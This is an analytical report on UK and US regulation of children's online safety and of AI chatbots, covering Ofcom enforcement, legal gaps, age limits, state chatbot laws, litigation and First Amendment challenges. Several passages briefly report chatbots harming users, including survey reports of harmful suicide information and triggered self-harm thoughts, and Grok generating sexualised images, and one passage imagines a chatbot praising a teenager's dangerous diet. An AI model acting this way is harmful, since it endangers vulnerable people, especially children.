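EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026) reported that, according to Ofcom's own review, the share of children who encountered harmful content did not change significantly in the first nine months of the child-safety duties.

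This result is disappointing, but it doesn't prove that the codes have failed. A child who saw one harmful post counts the same as a child who saw hundreds, so the share of children affected could stay level while the amount of harmful content they saw fell. Some companies may also have introduced the measures late or badly, in which case the figure reflects compliance more than the design of the codes. Ofcom plans to publish a revised Children's Register, which sets out the evidence on risks to children, by January 2027.

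Age checks had a faster and more visible effect. Ofcom estimated that daily use of virtual private networks, which can make a British user appear to be abroad, roughly doubled to more than 1.4 million people in the weeks after the duties began. Daily use had fallen to about 900,000 by November 2025. The estimate doesn't separate children avoiding the checks from adults protecting their privacy.

Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Its early fines were far smaller and mostly concerned pornography or a failure to answer questions. In October 2025 it fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for not responding to information requests. In December it fined AVS Group, which ran 18 pornography sites, £1 million for inadequate age checks. Missing age checks are relatively easy to prove because an investigator can visit the site. Ofcom needs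 the company's data or many test accounts to show that a feed recommends too much harmful content.

Ministers were dissatisfied with the pace. In June 2026 the technology secretary asked for an urgent review of Ofcom's enforcement capabilities, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move* (2026). Ofcom will get another £20 million next year, funded by industry fees.

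Parliament has also tried to preserve evidence for inquests. Section 247 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* will require coroners in England and Wales to notify Ofcom within five working days of learning of the death of a child aged 5 to 17, unless there will be no investigation or the child's internet use is clearly irrelevant. Ofcom can then order companies to keep records of what the child saw. The duty on coroners was not in force when the Act passed in April.

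### Criticism from two directions

The Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity set up in Molly Russell's memory, thinks the codes are too weak. When Ofcom published them, Molly's father, Ian Russell, said they lacked ambition and would not prevent more deaths like hers. Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, described them as a "reset" for children online.

In August 2025 the foundation published the results of tests using accounts that posed as a 15-year-old girl who had already engaged with posts about suicide, self-harm and depression. It judged 97% of the videos recommended by Instagram Reels to be harmful, and 96% of those on TikTok's main feed. Meta and TikTok disputed the findings. Ofcom correctly replied that its measures had come into force after the tests, which ran between November 2024 and March 2025. The tests show what the feeds could recommend to a user who had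 shown an interest in such material, not what an average teenager saw. They would be a good baseline for repeating the experiment now.

Free-expression groups have the opposite concern, that companies will hide too much. *Free expression online*, a guide from the digital-rights organisation Open Rights Group, describes how the Act affects content moderation and the rights of users and internet businesses. The concern is plausible because a company risks a large fine if it leaves harmful material in a child's feed, and much less if it wrongly hides a harmless post. A classifier may not reliably distinguish a post that promotes an eating disorder from one by somebody recovering from it, and the recovery post may be what a child with the illness needs.

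Ofcom responds that the children's codes don't stop adults from seeing legal content and that its guidance distinguishes recovery material from content that promotes harm. Companies must also consider freedom of expression when they choose their measures. These safeguards are reasonable in principle, but they depend on how accurately companies classify posts. An adult who refuses an age check may also get the children's version of a service.

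The two complaints are compatible, because a feed can wrongly hide recovery posts while still recommending bleak videos that the classifier has missed. Published rates of both errors for each kind of content would be more useful in this argument than the number of posts removed.

### Which chatbots the Act missed

The *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023) has no category for chatbots, so whether it covers one depends on how the product works. The Act defines a search service as one that is or includes a search engine, and a user-to-user service as one that lets people encounter content from other users. It has separate rules for services that publish pornography themselves.

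A chatbot falls outside the Act if people can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases to produce its answers, and it doesn't generate pornographic content. *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Osborne Clarke, attributes these three tests to Ofcom. The table applies them to some common products.

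| Product | Position under the Act as passed |
|---|---|
| A companion app that writes its own replies and has no sharing or web search | Not covered |
| A general assistant that searches the live web | Covered as a search service, though its duties may not extend to conversations without a search |
| An app where users publish characters for others to talk to | Covered as a user-to-user service |
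| A social network's own built-in chatbot | The network is covered, but its duties may not extend to the chatbot's replies |
| A tool that generates pornographic images | Covered by the rules on age checks for pornography |

The uncertainty about built-in chatbots arises because a network's safety duties concern content from users. *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, points out that a chatbot controlled by the company doesn't produce user-generated content. The company may have to consider the chatbot in its risk assessment without having to act on what it writes. The rules on pornography exclude pornography that consists only of text, so a companion chatbot that engages in written sexual role-play can fall outside them.

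Peart and colleagues write that general-purpose assistants have fallen outside the Act's narrow definitions. This is a fair description of assistants used without search, but it is too broad because many now search the web. ChatGPT raises the same problem under the Digital Services Act.

About eight in ten UK children and two-thirds of adults use chatbots, and some in both groups turn to them for companionship, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). Peart and colleagues cite a survey of 2,000 adults for the charity Mental Health UK, in which 37% had used a chatbot to support their mental health or well-being. Two-thirds of those users had chosen a general assistant. Of those who had sought this support, 20% said it had helped them avoid a potential crisis, while 11% reported receiving harmful information about suicide and 9% said a chatbot had triggered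 thoughts of self-harm or suicide. These are self-reports, so they can't establish how often chatbots helped or harmed people, but they suggest that both happen often enough to matter to a regulator.

### The power to bring more chatbots in

The Crime and Policing Act lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act to "AI services", which it defines as any internet service that can generate AI content, even if little of its content is AI-generated. The definition covers almost every chatbot and many shopping sites and office programs, but ministers can exempt particular kinds of service.

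Ministers can use the power only against illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI services to commit serious offences. They can apply the Act's duties on illegal content to chatbots, but not its separate duties to protect children from legal material. Suppose a chatbot praises a 13-year-old's dangerously strict diet. A social network might have to keep a video that did the same out of the child's feed. But the chatbot's reply may well be legal, and if so, the chatbot's operator would have no equivalent duty even after ministers use the power.

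Content that encourages suicide is a stronger case for the new rules, because encouraging or assisting suicide is a crime. But the offence requires intent, and a language model is not a person who can commit an offence. Ministers will need to settle in the regulations how the test applies to text that no human wrote, which they can do because they may amend the Act's provisions on bots.

Even then, Britain would not have the kind of crisis protocol that California and New York require. A duty on illegal content can require an operator to stop its chatbot from encouraging suicide. But a user's message such as "I don't want to wake up tomorrow" is not illegal content, so the duty wouldn't by itself require the operator to detect it or refer the user to a helpline. Ofcom could recommend referrals in a future code, if the regulations allow it.

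The government opened a consultation on 8 December 2026 about which services to cover and what to require of them. It closes on 26 January 2027, and regulations should follow later that year, according to *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). As an example of the gap in the current law, the department says Ofcom investigated the social network X over sexualised images created by the chatbot Grok, but could not investigate the stand-alone Grok service in the same way.

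Lauro Fava, a technology lawyer at Pinsent Masons, argued that chatbots would probably need tailored rules, which would add complexity to an Act he considers already too prescriptive. The case for tailored rules is reasonable, because the existing duties are designed for services that host or find content, while chatbots write it. A cross-party group of MPs and peers, however, called for stronger regulation of the AI services that children use, according to PoliticsHome's *Cross-Party MPs And Peers Demand Stronger Regulation Of AI Used By Children* (2026).

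A second law passed on the same day could be used to address harms that are legal. Part 3 of the *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026* (2026) lets ministers require internet services to prevent or restrict children's access to a whole service or to particular features. Ministers could use it to impose a time limit on chatbots, an option the government consulted on in the spring. So far the government has chosen narrower measures. In June it said that chatbots designed for sexual relationships or role-play would have to enforce a minimum age of 18, and that other chatbots would have to restrict similar features for children. It plans to introduce rules on sexualised features in May 2027. It does not appear to have announced break reminders, time limits or crisis protocols for chatbots.

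### Ofcom's further measures

In June 2025 Ofcom also proposed adding measures to its existing codes (Ofcom, *Online Safety*, 2025). On 16 November 2026 the government laid amendments to four codes before Parliament, together with a new code on technology for detecting illegal content. *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026), the online safety minister's statement, lists measures that include detecting previously unknown images of child sexual abuse and removing illegal content from children's recommender feeds.

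These additions are important for preventing abuse, but like the existing codes, they focus on content, so an endless feed could comply with all of them.

### A minimum age of 16 and a curfew for older teenagers

The government's more recent decisions directly address features that prolong use. On 8 December 2026 it laid regulations that would stop under-16s from holding accounts on certain social media services from 26 May 2027. Both Houses of Parliament must first approve them (EconoTimes, *UK Lays Rules That Would Raise Social Media Account Age to 16*, 2026). Ofcom is due to identify the large services covered by 7 May.

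According to DCMS's *Childhood first* (2026), the rule would cover platforms where people can view other users' content, if the platform also has either an infinite feed or a combination of persuasive features and prominent ways to interact with other users. Persuasive features include displayed likes, disappearing stories and recommender algorithms. The government expects the rule to cover TikTok, Instagram, YouTube, Snapchat, Discord and Pinterest, but not messaging apps or services such as Duolingo and Spotify.

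A platform can avoid the restriction by changing its design. In *Lisa Nandy's statement on social media regulations* (Nandy, 2026), the culture secretary presented this to the Commons as a choice between ending accounts for under-16s and removing the addictive features. That choice gives companies a much stronger reason to remove an infinite feed than any duty to show a reminder. Whether they remove it will depend on cost, and some may exclude children instead, as they might under California's AB 1709. The Molly Rose Foundation was among the charities that opposed a blanket ban in January 2026, preferring stronger rules on how platforms work.

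The new age limit also needs a different kind of age check. Existing methods mostly separate adults from children. Credit card checks, for example, can't separate 15-year-olds from 16-year-olds, because neither can have a credit card. The government asked Ofcom to quickly study which methods can verify that someone is over 16. Facial age estimation will make mistakes for people close to 16, so many 16- and 17-year-olds may need to provide documents.

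Iptegrity's *UK to have children's social media ban by summer 2027* argues that age checks using identity documents, biometrics or behavioural tracking carry inherent privacy and security risks. *UK unveils rules to ban children under 16 from social media* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, reviewed 14 age-assurance providers and concluded that checks can work without threatening people's privacy. Both can be right, because the safety of a method depends on whether the provider deletes the data promptly.

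Under-16s might still be able to watch an endless feed without logging in. The government has promised to close that loophole in a second set of regulations, which it will lay before Parliament no later than May 2027. If Parliament takes some weeks to approve them, the ban on accounts could begin while logged-out feeds are still available.

The second set will also contain Britain's first stopping points for feeds. In July 2026 the government proposed a six-hour curfew from midnight for 16- and 17-year-olds. *UK unveils plans for social media curfew for older teens* (ABC News, 2026) described the curfew as voluntary. The plan also included default limits on infinite scrolling (Stanciuc, *UK social media curfew proposed for older teens*, 2026). In December ministers listed overnight curfews and switching off autoplay and personalised feeds. All of these would be on by default, but the teenagers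 could change them.

A curfew that stays in place until someone removes it should work better than a prompt that a user dismisses every night. But in California parents decide whether to remove it, whereas a British 17-year-old could presumably switch it off permanently. Research on self-set limits suggests delaying any change to the setting until the next day. Teenagers would still control the curfew, but they would have to decide in advance rather than while lying awake with the app open.

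## Enforcement and constitutional challenges in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of Ofcom for feeds and chatbots. Attorneys general, local prosecutors and injured users enforce the state laws by suing. Companies can also sue, arguing that a law violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. By early December 2026, technology companies and their trade groups had challenged nearly all the social media laws described earlier. There appear to have been no reported penalties under the companion-chatbot laws and no constitutional challenges to them.

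### Who can sue, and for how much

| Law | Who can sue | Amount | What the claimant must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 243 | Anyone injured by a violation | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Injury in fact resulting from the violation |
| New York: Article 47 | Attorney general | Up to $15,000 a day | A violation |
| California: Adam's Law, public suit | Attorney general and certain local prosecutors | Per affected child, up to $5,000 for each negligent violation or $15,000 for each intentional one | A violation, and whether it was negligent or intentional |
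| California: Adam's Law, private suit | A harmed child, or a parent on the child's behalf | Actual damages | Actual harm: a financial loss above $1,000, serious emotional distress or another injury |

California's SB 243 relies on private suits, in which a successful claimant can recover legal fees and obtain an injunction, a court order to comply. The law names no public enforcer, but it leaves other laws in place, so the attorney general could probably treat a violation as an unlawful business practice under the state's Unfair Competition Law.

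Mitrani explains in *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* that the state's law doesn't expressly let users sue. Any penalties go to a suicide prevention fund. The daily cap on penalties doesn't appear to rise with the number of users, so even an operator with ten million users would owe at most $450,000 for omitting its notices for 30 days.

Penalties under Adam's Law rise with the number of children affected. If an operator negligently failed to apply the default time limits to 100,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $500 million. Among public prosecutors, only the attorney general can seek an injunction.

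Private suits under Adam's Law cover only some of the law's duties. The enacted text published by CalMatters lets families sue over the crisis protocol, usage reminders, default settings, AI notices and the listed kinds of conduct, but not over a skipped risk assessment, audit or age check. An earlier version described in a California Legislature analysis provided for punitive damages, which the enacted list of remedies doesn't mention. Private claimants also can't base an Unfair Competition Law claim on a violation of the law. Families can still bring negligence and product liability claims like those already filed against OpenAI and Character.AI.

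### What one missed reminder could cost

If an operator knows that a user is 15 and fails to send a break reminder that SB 243 requires, the teenager could claim at least $1,000 for that violation, plus legal fees. Two missed reminders a week for a year would bring the minimum to $104,000. If 10,000 teenagers each didn't receive one reminder, the combined minimum would be $10 million. However, the statute doesn't define a "violation", and the operator might argue that one faulty timer is one violation however many reminders it missed. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* noted that the right to sue had drawn attention because of the potential for significant damage claims.

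Claimants must prove an injury to recover those sums. Under the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, a company's breach of a statute isn't enough in federal court unless it caused the claimant concrete harm. California's courts don't have to apply that rule, but SB 243 uses the federal term "injury in fact". Lost sleep, serious distress or money spent on a subscription might qualify.

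The claimant must then show that the missing reminder caused that injury, which means persuading a court that the teenager would probably have stopped if the notice had appeared. Evidence that very few people stop when they see a reminder helps the operator and makes damages harder to win. Self-harm after a missing crisis referral would be a much clearer injury, though the operator could still point out that few people seem to follow referrals.

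Claims over missed reminders may also be short-lived, because Adam's Law deletes the reminder clause on 1 January 2027. California's courts have held that repealing a purely statutory right can end pending suits unless the legislature preserves them, and Adam's Law has no clause preserving them. A claimant could reply that SB 243's section on damages remains in force.

### Enforcement under older laws

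The largest recent recovery over addictive design came from suits that began before any of these chatbot laws existed. The Colorado Sun's *Colorado will get nearly $615M as Meta reaches $17B settlement with states* (2026) reported that 29 states had filed the case in 2023 and that the deal ended it before Mark Zuckerberg could testify to a jury. At New York's maximum penalty of $15,000 a day, a company would take about 3,100 years to owe $17 billion. The case ended without a verdict on the states' allegations, but the settlement shows that general laws can expose a company to far greater liability than a specific notice requirement does.

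The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, also has general powers. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how they make money from engagement, test for harm to children and enforce age limits. The FTC issued the orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The answers could include information about how companies weigh engagement against safety, which won't be available from state reports on crisis referrals.

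### What Character.AI's bankruptcy means for claimants

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing that attributes the bankruptcy to high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The company listed more than 200 possible creditors to notify. Disney may be interested in buying the company, according to Dent's *Character.AI just filed for bankruptcy, and former foe Disney may buy it* (2026).

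A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most private suits against the company. Families with claims for injury or death must normally file them with the bankruptcy court by a deadline, and they rank behind lenders that hold collateral. They may recover only a fraction of what they are owed unless insurance covers the rest. Families who settled in principle in January 2026 face the same risk if the company has not yet paid them. The pause doesn't ordinarily protect other defendants such as Google, so a family with a good claim against Google may still recover in full. A state can usually continue an enforcement case, but it can't collect a money judgment outside the bankruptcy.

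A sale raises a different problem because a bankruptcy court can let a buyer take assets free of most old claims. On 14 October, a coalition of attorneys general, including those of California and New York, gave notice that any sale must address "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The notice reserves the states' right to object later. It covers child safety and users' chat records, which may include what people wrote during a crisis. Whoever runs the service after a sale will be its operator under SB 243 and must comply from then on, even if the sale frees the buyer from old claims.

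### Is a compelled notice a fact or an opinion?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision about lawyers' advertising, a state can require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its own services if the requirement is reasonable and not unduly burdensome. Most other compelled messages face strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling purpose and the least restrictive means of achieving it.

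Colorado's pop-up law failed that test at a preliminary stage. The state argued that platforms engage in commercial speech and that the law required only factual information about health risks. NetChoice, whose members include Meta, YouTube and Snap, replied that the state was forcing companies to deliver the state's message.

Judge William Martínez sided with NetChoice on 6 November 2025, eight weeks before the law was due to take effect, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Order Granting Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025). He accepted that protecting children's health is a compelling interest but found that Colorado had probably not chosen the least restrictive means. The state had stressed that platforms could choose their own words, but Martínez thought this made no difference because the constitutional problem was making them speak at all. He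 could assess the law as a whole, without examining each company's algorithm, because every platform had essentially the same duty.

The dispute over whether Colorado's notices stated fact or opinion continued on appeal. Colorado called them "factual, research-based information" (MediaPost's *Colorado Battles Tech Group Over Media Warnings*, 2026). The Center for Democracy & Technology and other groups argued that the message was "neither factual nor uncontroversial" (MediaPost's *Digital Rights Watchdogs Blast Colorado Warning Label Law*, 2026). Forty-three states and the District of Columbia supported Colorado, arguing that the law could survive even strict scrutiny (Curley, *States, DC Urge 10th Circ. To OK Colo. Social Media Law*, 2026).

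Colorado's attorney general dropped the appeal on 2 December 2026, according to *NetChoice v. Weiser* (2026) by the Washington Legal Foundation, which had filed a brief against the law. The injunction therefore stands, but the appeals court never ruled. Judges in other states can follow Martínez's reasoning or reject it.

NetChoice has sued to halt AB 56, California's social media warning law, arguing that it makes platforms "act as a mouthpiece" for the government (Law360, *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*). On 13 November, it sued to halt New York's warning label law (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*), relying on the Colorado injunction (Law360, *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*). No court appears to have ruled on either request. NetChoice's challenge to Minnesota's label is also pending.

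AB 56 looks harder to defend than Colorado's law because it prescribes the exact wording of its warning. The statement that social media "has not been proven safe" may be literally true, but it also conveys a contested judgement about how worried a teenager should be. California can reply that the warning acknowledges possible benefits and attributes its claims to the Surgeon General, so nobody should mistake them for the platform's view. This may reduce confusion, but the platform must still display the message across most of the screen.

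A court could treat the two statements in SB 243's notice differently. The first, that the chatbot is not human, is a fact about the operator's own product that hardly anyone disputes, while the second is advice to take a break. SB 243 has a severability clause, which would let a court strike down the advice and keep the AI disclosure.

Crisis referrals raise another difficulty because they advertise someone else's service. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to a California rule that made pregnancy clinics tell patients about state-funded services, including abortion. An operator could likewise argue that 988 is not its own service. But a court would probably uphold the referral even under a demanding test, because a suicide hotline is far less controversial than abortion and the referral appears only when a user expresses suicidal thoughts.

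### Is a time limit a restriction on speech?

States argue that a time limit regulates how long someone uses a product, regardless of its content. A court that agrees the limit is content-neutral applies intermediate scrutiny, which requires the law to serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. Opponents reply that closing an app stops a child from reading or posting lawful material. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court held that video games are speech. It also doubted that a state can require parents' permission before children hear ideas the state considers unsuitable.

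In early 2026, a federal judge in Virginia largely accepted the opponents' argument and preliminarily blocked SB 854's one-hour limit. The judge observed that the law would stop a child from watching a long church service on YouTube but not similar programming on a streaming service. Parents could change the limit, but the judge found this insufficient because the state had restricted access first and left parents to restore it.

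Appeals courts have recently been more receptive to some restrictions on children's access. On 18 June 2026, a divided panel of the Sixth Circuit revived an Ohio law requiring parental consent before children under 16 use social media. According to Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Revives Ohio’s Social Media Limits for Minors* (2026), the court also held that NetChoice was not the right party to assert children's own rights. This could affect challenges to time limits, which restrict users at least as directly as companies. Masnick and Gellis, who write about NetChoice cases for the technology blog Techdirt, criticize the trend. Masnick accused the Ohio majority of relying on horror stories while ignoring evidence that social media's effects are more complicated.

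California's SB 976, which restricts personalised feeds and sets a default time limit on them, has fared better in court than Virginia's law. In December 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) blocked parts of the law, including its limits on notifications, but left the restriction on feeds in place. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit declined to block most of the law, but it did block a rule hiding "like" counts by default.

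Google, Meta and TikTok then brought their own challenges. In August 2026 Judge Edward Davila rejected their requests for an injunction, reasoning that a personalised feed is a "mirror" of the user's interests and not the company's speech (Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). By 17 August California was opposing another attempt to block the restrictions, according to MediaPost's *California Blasts Platforms' Bid To Block Algo Restrictions* (2026). A ranking formula that predicts what someone will watch looks more like a mirror than an editor's choice, but companies also choose the formula's weights and demote some content, and a higher court might see those choices as expression.

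EPIC argued that courts couldn't judge SB 976's age checks before the state had decided which methods to accept, and the Ninth Circuit agreed that the challenge was premature. That argument will soon stop protecting the law, because the duty to check ages begins on 1 January 2027 and companies will then have actual rules to contest.

Newer restrictions on feeds also face lawsuits. Meta, TikTok and Google have asked a federal court to stop a California ban on addictive features for children that takes effect in January (Lecher, 2026, *California’s new teen social media law challenged in court*). That description matches AB 1709. NetChoice has also sued over New York's SAFE for Kids Act (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*).

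No one appears to have challenged Adam's Law. Its main duties don't begin until July 2027, and OpenAI endorsed it. Even the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a letter opposing the bill unless amended, called the bill "an important step in the right direction".

The time limits in Adam's Law resemble Virginia's, and they apply even to schoolwork. But California can argue, as Virginia could not, that ending a session may stop a chatbot's safety measures from weakening. This argument supports the one-hour limit better than the two-hour daily total.

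### Is a chatbot's output speech at all?

If a chatbot's replies are not speech, a state can limit them much as it limits the features of any other product. The main ruling on this question so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit over Sewell Setzer's death. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case and declined to hold, at that stage, that Character.AI's output was speech. She found that the companies had compared chatbots to games and films without explaining why words assembled by a language model were expressive.

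The decision was narrower than many summaries suggested. Conway did not rule that chatbot output can never be speech, and she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive information. She let product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than ideas expressed in the conversations. The parties settled before an appeals court could review the ruling, so it binds no other judge.

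Supporters of First Amendment protection for chatbot replies point out that people choose a model's training data, instructions and character, and that users read the replies for information, comfort or entertainment. The First Amendment protects listeners as well as speakers, so it might cover a reply even if the software has no message of its own. Opponents answer that often no one, including the operator, chooses or approves individual replies. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated some content moderation as expression but left open whether the same applies to algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour.

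Davila's "mirror" reasoning doesn't apply directly to chatbots, because they write new text instead of selecting other people's posts. Their output therefore looks more like speech, though whose speech it is remains an open question. A court could reasonably protect much of what chatbots write and still allow liability for dangerous design, as courts do for other products that contain words.

### Which mandates are most secure

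The table runs from the most to the least secure, as the law stands in early December 2026.

| Mandate | Argument for it | Argument against it | Outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI disclosure | States a fact about the operator's own product | Repeated notices interrupt fiction and reach users who already know | Strong |
| Crisis protocol and referral | Preventing suicide is a compelling aim, and the user's own words trigger the message | Compels operators to promote another organisation's service | Fairly strong |
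| Limits on personalised feeds | Ranking reflects the user's behaviour | Ranking involves editorial choices | Good so far in California |
| Break reminder | Brief, mild and easy to comply with | Gives advice, with little evidence that it works | Uncertain |
| Risk assessment | Makes companies examine their own products | Can make companies state opinions about harmful content | Uncertain |
| Default time limit | Neutral about content, and a parent can change it | Cuts off lawful speech until a parent acts | Weak for feeds; untested for chatbots |
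| Bans on particular replies | Target manipulation of children by a product | Single out speech by its content | Depends on whether output is speech |
| Health warning on feeds | Informs children about possible harm | Forces companies to repeat a disputed opinion | Weak |

Risk assessment requirements can be open to constitutional challenge even though they don't change what users see. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit upheld a block on a California requirement that online businesses report how their services might expose children to harmful content, and the Colorado order relies on that decision. The assessments in Adam's Law are easier to defend because the law focuses on harm from the chatbot itself, but an operator must still evaluate what its chatbot may write.

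Evidence about effectiveness matters in court because a state that must justify a burden on speech has to show that its measure will help. Legislators face a difficult tradeoff because break reminders, which burden speech only slightly, barely change use. Limits that users cannot override are more likely to change it, but they restrict more speech.

### Federal bills and pre-emption

Congress could make much of this litigation irrelevant by pre-empting state laws, either with a federal standard or by forbidding states to regulate. It does not appear to have done so for companion chatbots. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

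In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers unlawful. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the government would still have to win in court. The order also called for a national AI law that would displace some state laws but not their child-safety protections.

The GUARD Act, a late 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to disclose every 30 minutes that they are not human. The House's SAFE Bots Act, also from late 2025, would, as introduced, require a break reminder for minors after three continuous hours and a crisis referral. It would also pre-empt state laws on the same matters, which would give companies a single set of rules but could reduce protection for children in states with stricter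 laws. California's time limits, if they survive in court, would be better than a federal three-hour reminder.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, an older federal statute, already limits some claims because it generally protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. It helps platforms more than chatbot operators, because a chatbot writes its own replies. Adam's Law also provides that it doesn't require an operator to violate federal law.

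Neither the GUARD Act nor the SAFE Bots Act appears to have become law by early December 2026. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it, and Washington's and Oregon's chatbot laws will already be in force.
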